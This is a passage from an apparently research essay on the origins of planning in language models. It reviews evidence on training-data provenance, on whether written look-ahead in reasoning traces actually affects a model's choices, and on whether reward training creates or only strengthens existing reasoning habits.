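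Recitation is stronger evidence. Gemma 3's developers measured how much it had memorised by giving it 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% changed. An outside researcher could try the same test with a published reasoning trace. If the model continued a long and unusual trace word for word, it had almost certainly seen the trace or a copy of it. Failing the test would be much weaker evidence that the model hadn't seen the trace, because a model can learn from text without being able to repeat it. Gemma 3 learned from trillions of tokens, yet it recites long passages far less often than earlier Google models.

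Researchers can also compare two models' styles or unusual errors. Similarities may indicate that one model was trained on the other's outputs, but two models trained on the same websites will also resemble each other. A company can get better evidence by planting a watermark, a secret statistical pattern in its model's choice of words. If another model's outputs show the same pattern, that model was probably trained on the first one's text. Only someone who knows the pattern can run this test, and it can't detect training on outputs that predate the watermark.

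Even a test that identifies a source of a model's training text doesn't show that the model learned to plan from that source. A model might learn facts and a polite tone from another company's assistant and learn to plan rhymes from poetry. To connect the planning to a source, researchers would have to retrain the model without that source.

### A model with open training data

OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, is the main contrast to these partial records. The institute published the training data for each stage, along with the code and copies of the model from different points in training. The mid-training mixture deliberately includes reasoning traces. An auditor can check the data for such traces and search it for couplets or any other planned text.

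Having the complete collection of training documents is a large advantage, but it doesn't remove the confound. The documents don't record how their writers worked, so we can't learn from them which poets chose the rhyme first. We also can't reliably separate human writing from model outputs that someone posted without a label. The greatest value of having the collection is that other researchers can change the data and repeat the training.

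### Which claims each model can support

None of the pretraining described here involved outcome pressure without examples, so no result from one of these models can show by itself that such pressure produces planning. The models differ in which narrower claims they can support. Where the table refers to a base model, the claim would have to be tested on the base model itself, because fine-tuning can add other sources.

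| Model | Known sources of planning | What remains unknown | What planning in it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Human text, including verse (a safe assumption) | Most of its data, and any teacher | That the model plans, with no firm claim about the source |
| Gemma-3-27B | Human text; a teacher's word probabilities | The teacher's identity and training | That a model with a machine teacher can plan |
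| Gemma 2 27B, base | Human text | The amount of machine-written text in its data | That pretraining can produce planning without a teacher's word probabilities |
| Qwen3-14B, base | Human text; trillions of tokens from Qwen2.5 models; a reasoning stage | The exact amount of synthetic text, and how much was verse or traces | That predicting a mixture of human and machine text can produce planning |
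| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Web pages and e-books, including OpenAI models' answers and, by DeepSeek's inference, many reasoning traces | The amount of each | That planning can develop without deliberately added synthetic text |
| OLMo 3, base | Published data, including reasoning traces in mid-training | How the authors worked, and which unlabelled web text came from models | Which documents could have taught it to plan and, after retraining without them, whether they were necessary |

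## Checking whether written-out planning affects the answer

A reasoning model playing a board game may write pages of "if I go here, they will go there" before it moves. It could have learned to write such sentences from reasoning traces in its training data without learning to use them to choose moves. Written look-ahead is planning only if it affects the model's choice, just as a rhyme represented at a newline must affect the next line to count as planning.

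### How to test a trace

Researchers can predict the model's answer from its trace and check whether including the look-ahead improves the prediction. Like a probe, this method finds correlations. To get causal evidence, they can delete or corrupt part of the trace and have the model answer again. They can also compare runs in which the same model writes more or less, which shows whether the extra writing helps but not which part of it helps.

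Results from one task may not carry over to another. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step of a correct solution, removed the steps after it, and had the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, 22.3% on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that were harder for the model. The kinds of error used on GSM8K differed from those used on the other two tests, but a large gap remained when Jia and Mu used the same kinds on easy and hard problems. On easy problems, the model mostly continued as if the error weren't there.

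Corruption tests can also pick up a model's copying of a stated answer instead of its use of the reasoning. Many traces end with a line such as "The answer is 24", which the model may copy. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the last third of worked arithmetic solutions, and the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell by 76 percentage points. When the answer line was removed first, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The effect almost disappeared in a 32-billion-parameter model. Garcia recommends measuring how often the model is right from the question alone, noting where the trace states its answer, and corrupting every part of the trace in turn.

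*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that the steps a model writes after it has settled on an answer have little effect on that answer. Deleting the end of a trace may therefore leave the answer unchanged even if the earlier steps strongly influenced it.

### Search trees from four-in-a-row

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, applied all three approaches to four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is probably much rarer online than chess or Go, so models are less likely to have memorised good moves.

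The researchers held a tournament among 27 models, in which every pair played four games. Only 14 models gave readable reasoning traces, 9,696 in total, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic return summaries of their models' reasoning. GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree, with the model's candidate moves at depth 1, the opponent's replies at depth 2, and so on. A person did the same for 140 traces. GPT-5's tree matched the person's exactly in 75% of them and had the same maximum depth in 98.6%.

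The trees were shallow. The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 moves across the models, counting each side's turn as a move, and no model averaged more than 3.48. Earlier research on people playing the same game estimated their depth at 4 to 6 moves, but it inferred depth from the moves people made, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

Chen and colleagues then asked how much of each tree they needed to predict the move. They used a formula *h*(*s*) that scores a position *s* by counting features such as three in a row with space for a fourth, and fitted its weights separately for each language model. They compared four rules for using these scores:

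- The full-tree model scores the positions at the ends of the written lines and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the move that is best for them.
- The myopic model scores only the position immediately after each candidate move.
- The discount model mixes the two.
- The no-tree model ignores the trace and scores every legal move.

In the discount model, the value of a position that the trace explores further is

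*V*(*s*) = (1 − *γ*) *h*(*s*) + *γ* *V*(*s*′),

where *s*′ is the best next position in the trace for whoever is about to move. Setting *γ* to 0 gives the myopic model, and setting it to 1 gives the full-tree model. Each rule makes the probability of a move proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value.

In an invented example, move A leads to a position that scores 3, but the opponent has a reply that reduces the score to −2. Move B scores 1, and the opponent's best reply reduces it to 0. The myopic model gives A a probability of 88%, while the full-tree model gives it 12%. The discount model gives B the higher probability when *γ* is above 0.5.

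The language models behaved as if they preferred A. The myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model for all 13 language models that Chen and colleagues could fit (a fourteenth left too few usable traces). In turns where only one of these two models predicted the actual move, the myopic model was right 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. The fitted *γ* was close to zero for every language model. The no-tree model did worse than the others, so the traces contained useful information, mainly about which moves the language model was considering.

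To check that their method could tell the two rules apart, Chen and colleagues generated artificial moves from each rule. The fitting procedure identified the right rule for 12 of the 13 language models. They also repeated the analysis with a more general set of board features, in case the original set favoured shallow search. The myopic model still fitted better every time, but *γ* rose to 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, and to 0.21 and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at high and medium effort, so these models may make some use of deeper lines.

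I think these checks leave one weakness uncovered. Traces rarely list every reply. If a model writes out the opponent's reply to its favourite move but not to the other candidates, the full-tree model scores the favourite after the opponent has replied and the other candidates before any reply. This could make the favourite look worse than it is, and so make the full-tree model look worse at predicting moves. The formula's factor for whose turn it is may correct part of the problem.

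### Deleting the look-ahead

The pruning experiment doesn't depend on any scoring formula. Chen and colleagues took traces from three models, removed selected paragraphs, and had the model choose again immediately after reading what remained. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision, which answers part of Garcia's objection. As a control, they made the same cuts to the longest branch about a move the model hadn't chosen.

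| Paragraphs missing from the trace | Move changed (chosen branch) | Move changed (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision only | 0.0% to 2.1% | No separate control |
| Final decision and the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| As above, but with paragraphs about the candidate move alone put back | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| As above, with paragraphs about the opponent's replies also put back | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

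Removing all of the text about the chosen move often changed which move the model chose, but almost all of this effect came from paragraphs that mention no later move.

Those paragraphs may include verdicts, such as "this square looks strong", that the model wrote after looking ahead. The look-ahead could have shaped those verdicts, and deleting it afterwards would not undo that. A better test would be to change a deep line before the verdict, for example by giving the opponent a winning reply, and then let the model continue writing, as Jia and Mu did.

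The prediction results don't share this weakness, because they concern the moves the models originally made. Together, the two experiments are fairly good evidence that these models chose mostly by judging the position one move ahead. The experiments covered one game and mostly open models from 2025, and newer models may make more use of what they write.

Research on the activations of small models suggests something similar. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used rewards to train language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe. The best model chose an optimal move about three-quarters of the time, but its activations mainly represented whose turn it was and how far the game had gone, and only weakly represented strategic situations such as the need to block. Nagar and Tan had learned their dictionary of features from general text, so it may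 have lacked features specific to the game.

### Evidence that the writing helps

Chen and colleagues also found that models with larger search trees won more games, both across the tournament and within families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Different models vary in many other ways, so the most useful comparison is between GPT-OSS-120B at high and medium reasoning effort. It wrote larger trees and won more often at high effort. Since the weights were the same, the extra deliberation must have caused the improvement.

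This is compatible with models ignoring deep lines, because a model that deliberates longer also considers more candidate moves. When Chen and colleagues used breadth and depth together to predict win rates, breadth improved the prediction but depth had no detectable effect. With so few models, they could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth.

Good search looks slightly different in Go problems. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) extracted search trees from models' traces on 600 problems about whether a group of stones can survive. Stronger models tended to find the right first move earlier and spend more of the trace on it, and a longer trace didn't necessarily mean a better search. Even Gemini-3.1-Pro fell from 80% on easy problems with four options to 19% on hard problems with none. Bai and colleagues measured how the models organised their search, but did not delete parts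 of it to see whether the answers changed.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might write deep lines and not use them. Transformers may be bad at carrying values back through a tree spread over a long text. The models may also make more mistakes about positions further ahead, in which case ignoring them is sensible. And thinking ahead takes effort for a person, whereas a model may have little reason to stop writing look-ahead that doesn't help.

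### Models trained on the traces of search programs

The four-in-a-row traces came from models whose training was complicated and partly secret. Other researchers have trained small networks from scratch on the written record of a search program, so we know where those networks' search came from.

*Beyond A\** used A\*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths. A\* keeps a list of positions it could explore next and always takes the one with the lowest

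*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the cost of getting there and *h* is an estimate of the cost still to come. The training traces recorded each position that A\* added to the list or finished with, and then gave the solution. On new Sokoban puzzles, a 45-million-parameter network trained on these traces found an optimal solution 90.8% of the time. The same network trained on solutions alone managed 86.8%.

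The researchers then had the network write 32 traces for each training puzzle. They kept the shortest if it was shorter than the original and still ended in an optimal solution, and trained the network on the new collection. After three rounds, the network, called Searchformer, solved 93.7% of the puzzles optimally and wrote traces 26.8% shorter on average than those of A\*. The network first learned to search by imitation, and training on selected traces of its own then made its search more efficient.

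Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They wrote 12 search strategies and recorded 500,000 attempts, about 57% of which succeeded. A network trained on these records, including the failures, solved 51% of new problems, compared with 26% for one trained on clean solutions to all 500,000 problems. The written search almost necessarily affects the answer here, because the answer is whichever branch of the trace reaches the target. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) extended this kind of training to more complex games.

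A network trained to copy a search program also copies its faults. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained one network on traces of depth-first search, which follows each path to its end before backing up, and another on correct solutions alone. Both networks got the same amount of computation at test time. The search network used it to write one long trace, while the solution network made many separate attempts and needed only one to be correct.

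The solution network did better on Countdown, and the search network did better on Sudoku. In Countdown, the search network tended to make many mistakes on the problems where depth-first search also made many, while the solution network usually needed fewer than ten attempts. The program that wrote the training traces solved only 57% of the Countdown problems, and the search network did not improve when Qin and colleagues increased its size from 3 million to 144 million parameters. In Sudoku, where the program solved nearly every puzzle, larger search networks did improve.

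Qin and colleagues also trained a Countdown network on traces that left out one step of the search. It did about as well as the solution network, so it had apparently learned to work out the missing step internally. A written trace can therefore understate how much planning a network does, as well as overstate it.

The original search network improved after reinforcement learning on the same problems, solving nearly 70% of the test set, and its search resembled depth-first search less closely. Reinforcement learning can evidently change a search method that a network has copied, but this result doesn't show whether it could have created such a method.

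### Traces from the wrong maze

A network trained on search traces might do better because it learns to search, or because writing anything in a familiar format helps it. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations by giving networks traces from other problems.

Researchers trained networks of about 380 million parameters to find a path through 30 × 30 mazes. One network learned from mazes paired with their own A\* traces and solutions. Another learned from the same mazes and solutions, but with the traces shuffled so that each described the search of an unrelated maze. A program checked every step of the traces that the networks wrote.

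On new mazes of the same type, the network trained on correct traces found a valid path 79.9% of the time, the one trained on shuffled traces 83.3%, and one trained without traces 10.0%. On a different type of maze, the network trained on shuffled traces found a valid path 89.1% of the time and the one trained on correct traces 56.2%. The networks trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace.

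These networks still had to find a path through each new maze, and a written search of a different maze can't have supplied it. Any planning they did must have happened in their activations, where a researcher who read only the traces would have missed it. The extra text may have helped by allowing them more computation.

As Valmeekam and colleagues increased the proportion of shuffled traces, accuracy fell and then recovered. They think a consistent format matters more than correct content. *Position* (2025), a paper from the same research group, suggests something similar. Reinforcement learning didn't reliably repair the traces. In one network trained on correct traces, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

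The experiment shows that traces can help without containing a relevant search. It doesn't show that the network trained on correct traces solved mazes without using its own traces, because two networks can reach similar accuracy in different ways. To test that, researchers would have to corrupt the network's trace while it was solving a maze.

### What the use of a trace says about its origin

Look-ahead that doesn't affect a model's answer suggests that the model has copied the form of planning. Suppose it writes out five moves but decides based only on the first. The other four have no obvious use, and they probably resemble something in its training data. But reinforcement learning could also preserve or even lengthen unused look-ahead, because a reward for correct answers doesn't penalise useless text.

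If look-ahead affects the answer, the model is planning, but it may have learned to plan from a planner. The Countdown networks, for example, produce their answers through written search, and we know they learned it from a program because the researchers supplied the traces. A network that had discovered depth-first search by trial and error could respond in the same way to every deletion or corruption of its written search.

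The order of a model's search can be a better clue to the search's origin than whether the model uses it. Qin and colleagues recognised depth-first search in their network's mistakes and saw the resemblance weaken after reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues measured how far their network's search overlapped with each of the 12 strategies it had learned from, and found that it didn't mainly follow any one of them. Both groups knew which teachers to compare with, but a commercial language model's possible teachers include millions of people and an unknown number of other models. A search that matches none of the known candidates could therefore still be a copy.

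## Separating what reward training adds from what the text supplied

When developers use reinforcement learning to reward a language model for correct answers, they apply outcome pressure, but nearly always to a base model that has already learned from planned text. Some of the finished model's planning may therefore have existed before reward training. To find out how much, researchers need to compare the same model before and after reward training, and to know what text the base model learned from.

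### Creating, selecting and strengthening a habit

Suppose a model has the habit of checking whether its reasoning is leading towards the goal and going back if it isn't. Reward training might have created this habit, selected it from several that the model already had, or strengthened it. Each would leave different evidence:

| Effect of reward training | Base model beforehand | Model afterwards |
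|---|---|---|
| Strengthened a habit | Shows it in some samples | Shows it more often, or carries it out more reliably |
| Selected a habit | Shows several, with little regard to the problem | Uses the one that suits the problem, and no new ones |
| Created a habit | Never shows it in a very large number of samples, and had no examples of it in its text | Shows it, and needs it to get the answer |

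Creation is the hardest to establish, because researchers have to show that the habit was absent. They usually rely on pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@256 of 92%. It also has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so a long run of failures on one problem doesn't prove that the model can't solve it.

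Most of the studies count correct answers or look for certain kinds of phrases in the written reasoning. A model can write out look-ahead without using it, so a model that writes more of these phrases isn't necessarily planning more.

### R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the best-known language model to have learned to reason at length from rewards alone. DeepSeek trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base by group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of outputs, 16 in this case, and a program gives each one a reward *r*ᵢ. The output's advantage is

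*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / sd(*r*),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes the words of outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far each update can move the model.

If 4 of the 16 outputs earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Every word in an output gets the same advantage, so the advantage doesn't show which step helped. If all 16 outputs are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model can't learn from the difference.

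The rewards followed fixed rules. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for placing its reasoning and answer between the required tags, so it had to write some reasoning, but none of the rules applied to the content of that reasoning.

DeepSeek tested the model on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's average score on the 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, during which it wrote about 5.3 million outputs. The outputs became much longer, and the model checked its work and tried alternatives more often. Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length, so some of the gain came from having more room to write.

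Checking and backtracking may have been rare habits in the base model that reward training made common. The base model already succeeded in about one attempt in six, and its web data included answers by OpenAI's models, so the result doesn't show that reward created these habits.

### A base model from before public reasoning models

DeepSeek ran a control that answers part of this objection. It used Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI launched o1, the first public reasoning model. About 10,000 updates of reward training produced Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero, which scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025. Alibaba's fine-tuned version, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, scored 7.9% and 4.6%, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

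The base model can't have learned from traces written by o1 or later reasoning models, so reward training can evidently produce good reasoning without them. The model also can't have memorised the AIME 2025 answers in pretraining, because Alibaba released it before that competition.

However, the control leaves a lot of planned text in place. Alibaba trained the Qwen2-Math base models on a mathematical corpus of 700 billion tokens (*Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, 2024). Some of it came from an earlier model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which extracted and refined existing questions and answers and wrote new ones. Qwen2-Math-7B was therefore trained on worked solutions written by both people and a model.

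DeepSeek says the base model, Qwen2-Math-7B, had not been exposed to "any reasoning trajectory data". Yet it inferred that DeepSeek-V3-Base had seen many reasoning traces because its training data included mathematics and code. By that standard, Qwen2-Math-7B must have seen many too.

The control also lacks a score for the base model before reward training. The published comparison instead uses Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a fine-tuned relative of the model that DeepSeek trained, so we can't tell how much of the difference between 7.9% and 22.3% came from reward training.

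DeepSeek's early failures suggest that the starting model matters a great deal. DeepSeek first tried reward training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their outputs grew longer but became repetitive. DeepSeek concludes that reward training needs a sufficiently large model. But Qwen2-Math-7B did improve, even though it is no larger than the smaller of these two models, so its mathematical pretraining may have mattered as much as size.

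### Distillation and reward on the same base model

DeepSeek also compared reward training with distillation, using Qwen2.5-32B as the base model for both. One copy had more than 10,000 steps of reward training on mathematics, code and science problems. The other had only fine-tuning on 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Reward training | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
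| MATH (competition problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The Qwen team likewise found that distillation worked better for its small models. But the comparison is weaker evidence about what reward can do in general, because the distilled model learned partly from the results of outcome-based reward training on R1, a much larger model.

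### Why the same reward helps some models more

If reward mainly strengthens existing habits, models that begin with better habits should gain more from it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with Countdown, the number game from Gandhi's earlier *Stream of Search*. They gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same 250 steps of reward training. Both models scored similarly low at the start, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%.

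The researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' reasoning: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reward training. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of these behaviours written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet before reward training, it improved as much as Qwen did. Examples with the right behaviours but wrong answers worked equally well. Meaningless filler of the same length didn't help, so the benefit came from the behaviours and not just from extra writing.

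In the Llama model that had seen examples of all four behaviours, reward training made checking and backtracking more common. It made setting subgoals and working backwards, the two closest to planning as defined here, less common. This may be because Countdown suits trial and error, but it shows that rewarding results can weaken a planning habit if another habit leads to the reward more easily.

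Gandhi and colleagues then changed the pretraining text instead of the fine-tuning examples. They had a model classify 200,000 documents from two mathematical collections, OpenWebMath and FineMath, and found that checking and backtracking were infrequent even there. From OpenWebMath they built one training set rich in the four behaviours and another that contained very little of them. They rewrote both in the same question-thought-answer format, with 8.3 million tokens in each. Llama matched Qwen's improvement under reward after further pretraining on the rich set, but improved little after pretraining on the other.

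This experiment is the best evidence that reward training strengthens habits a model has already learned from text, because the researchers changed the text and kept the reward the same. It doesn't separate the effects of human and machine writing, because Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote the text. Llama had also been pretrained on other text before it was trained on the set with few of these behaviours, so the experiment doesn't show what reward training would do to a model that had never seen them.

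In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found more variety among ten base models, each rewarded only for correct answers to school and competition mathematics problems. Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B already checked their work and backtracked at the start of training, and how often they did so barely changed. In Mistral-Small-24B, the share of outputs with these behaviours rose from nearly 0% to about 50%. The older Mistral-7B showed no such increase, and its longer outputs were largely gibberish.

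Zeng and colleagues describe reflection in Mistral-Small-24B as emerging "from scratch". The change is larger than in the Qwen models, which they say learned from a lot of synthetic text, but a starting rate of "nearly 0%" could still include occasional checks. If one output in 500 included a check, and checking made a correct answer more likely, GRPO could make a habit that was already present common. We also can't tell from the experiment how often Mistral's pretraining text contained such checks.

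Reward training can also stall if useful habits are too rare. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reward training on eight kinds of puzzle. On most of them, the model learned to reason without backtracking. On Sudoku, its reward stayed at 0.1 out of 1, the reward for correct formatting alone, so it apparently almost never solved a puzzle.

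The researchers then fine-tuned the model on solutions built with a search program before applying the same reward. They varied how often the examples took a wrong path and returned:

| Puzzle | No backtracks in the examples | Best number of backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D (simple patterns) | 90.1% | 90.1%, with none |
| Countdown | 38.9% | 69.7%, with one |
| Sudoku | 14.4% | 28.9%, with five |

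Cai and colleagues found that reward alone failed on Sudoku, but reward after demonstrations from a search program could succeed. In these puzzles, the search program supplied the systematic backtracking and reward made it more effective. Their results also suggest that harder puzzles need examples with more backtracking, but this conclusion is less certain because the Sudoku results were erratic. The same model scored 0% after examples with either one or ten backtracks.

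### Whether the base model could already do it

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reward training mostly makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. They compared base models with reward-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The reward-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

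Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 hard school-level problems and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. They found the same pattern in programming, where guesses almost never pass all the tests.

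Their other main argument is weaker. They measured how predictable the reward-trained model's outputs were to the base model, and found them as predictable as the base model's own more typical outputs. The analysis used only two AIME problems, and it averaged over all the words in an output, which can hide a few important choices that the base model would rarely make.

Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.95 to each of 960 words in a 1,000-word solution and only 0.05 to each of the other 40. The perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a text is, would be about 1.18, where 1 means perfectly predictable. The solution would look ordinary by this measure, although the base model would almost never make all 40 of those choices.

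Reward training does seem to work through a small number of choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems with occasional help from its reward-trained version. Wherever the two models preferred different next words, they used the reward-trained model's choice. This happened at only about 4% of positions, but it recovered 90.5% of the gain from reward:

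| How the solution was written | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own preferred word where the two differ | 14.7% |
| Reward-trained model's preferred word where the two differ | 18.4% |
| Reward-trained model alone | 19.3% |

The reward-trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and that word alone accounted for about a third of the gain. One word can't teach a model mathematics, so this part of the gain must come from abilities the base model already had. The word may lead the base model into a kind of text that it had learned to continue carefully.

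The later choices contributed more and were harder to imitate. The reward-trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of position, its accuracy fell to 4.5%. Most of the useful replacements were ordinary words. The model had evidently learned from reward training which word to choose at particular points, not just how to sound reflective.

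This result fits reward training selecting and strengthening existing abilities better than it fits creating new ones, since the base model wrote 96% of each solution. It also shows that pass@k can understate what a model learned from reward training. After 256 attempts, the base and reward-trained models had each solved about 61% of the problems, while the combination had solved 67.5%. Pass@k missed some of what the reward-trained model had learned because its outputs had become less varied. The combination's lead over the reward-trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly missed significance.

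*SimpleRL-Zoo* reports the main counterexample to Yue and colleagues' finding. Reward-trained Mistral-Small-24B stayed at least 13 percentage points ahead of its base model for every *k* up to 128. Yue and colleagues had tested other models from the same project, mostly Qwen ones, so the results may differ because the base models started with different levels of ability. Mistral's lead might also disappear with more attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the reward-trained model led by almost 5 points after 128 attempts but had no lead after 256.

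Yue and colleagues also found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every *k* they tried. A teacher could therefore supply solutions that the base model rarely or never found, while reward training on a closely related model did not. They suggest that reward training might also do this with longer runs or better exploration. Their models were smaller and their training runs shorter than those of leading developers today.

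### Choosing between strategies that researchers supplied

Selection is easier to identify when researchers know which strategies a model has. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic puzzles that used unfamiliar symbols for the numbers 0 to 10. The model had to either apply a series of operations to a known number or find the starting number from a known result. It could reason forward through the operations or backward by undoing them, and each method suited one type of puzzle.

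They fine-tuned copies of the model on forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture, and then rewarded correct answers on longer puzzles:

| Strategies in the examples | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

Within about 40 steps, reward training taught the model with both strategies to select the one that suited each puzzle. In the backward-only model, it strengthened the existing strategy, raising accuracy at finding the starting number from 38.9% to 96.0%, but the model didn't improve at the other type of puzzle.

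Before reward training, the forward-only model solved only 10.7% of the puzzles that called for backward reasoning, so discovering that strategy could have earned it more reward. After training, it solved 11.0%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge in any of their experiments.

This is some evidence against creation, but the reward was a weak training signal. There are only 11 possible answers, so random guessing succeeds 9% of the time, and many of the rewarded outputs may have been lucky guesses. The runs were also short, at 500 to 1,000 steps, and included a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

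### Solutions the base model never produced

The strongest evidence that reward can produce something new comes from tasks on which the base model always fails. GRPO has trouble with such tasks because a group of outputs that all fail provides no signal. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that reward may unlock new behaviour near the edge of what the base model can do. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that, in many cases, reward training can succeed only if the base model already gives good answers a reasonable probability.

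Experiments had seemed to disagree about whether reward training can teach a model to combine skills without examples of the combination. Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on two functions separately could learn from reward to apply one after the other. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that their model learned to chain puzzles together only if its fine-tuning examples included some short chains.

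*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for the disagreement. Qu trained three small models, two Qwen models and Gemma-3-1B, on two operations: moving the first digit of a string to the end and adding three to the first digit. All three learned each operation almost perfectly but solved none of 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. After reward training, the Qwen models still solved none, while Gemma-3-1B solved 48% on average.

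Qu also found that, before reward training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which could be as few as 6 successes in 128,000 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for reward training to work. A base model that scores zero on a test set may therefore still produce rare successes that reward can strengthen, so researchers should also sample it heavily on the training problems.

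Qu first gave the three models 100 examples of combined operations. Reward training then improved all three, including their results with 64 attempts. For Qwen3-1.7B, pass@64 rose from 18% to 48%. Reward training can therefore help a model find solutions that the base model would rarely find even with many attempts, though here it built on demonstrations.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the most impressive case in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a new programming language for the factories and new families of puzzles, so no text could have contained the solutions. On one family, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 100 test puzzles with 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after reward training.

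Ordinary GRPO made no progress. Sun and colleagues succeeded by first giving partial credit for each test that a program passed, then switching to a reward only for programs that passed every test. The model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps after the switch, then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Like the points for each box in Sokoban, the partial credit guided the model without demonstrating a solution.

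This is good evidence that outcome pressure can lead a language model to a solution method that its text did not contain. But the pressure may have worked by improving abilities the model already had. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward training can build complex solutions that the base model lacked by improving the simpler steps they require. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, it will succeed about once in eight. A pass@128 test would almost certainly show a rise from zero, even though the model could already do every step.

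Sun and colleagues also don't show that reward created a habit of planning, because they measured whether the programs worked, not how the model arrived at them. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had learned from a great deal of planned text before it saw the game, so it could have applied a familiar way of planning to an unfamiliar problem. To conclude that reward created the habit, we would need evidence that the base model didn't plan in other tasks either.

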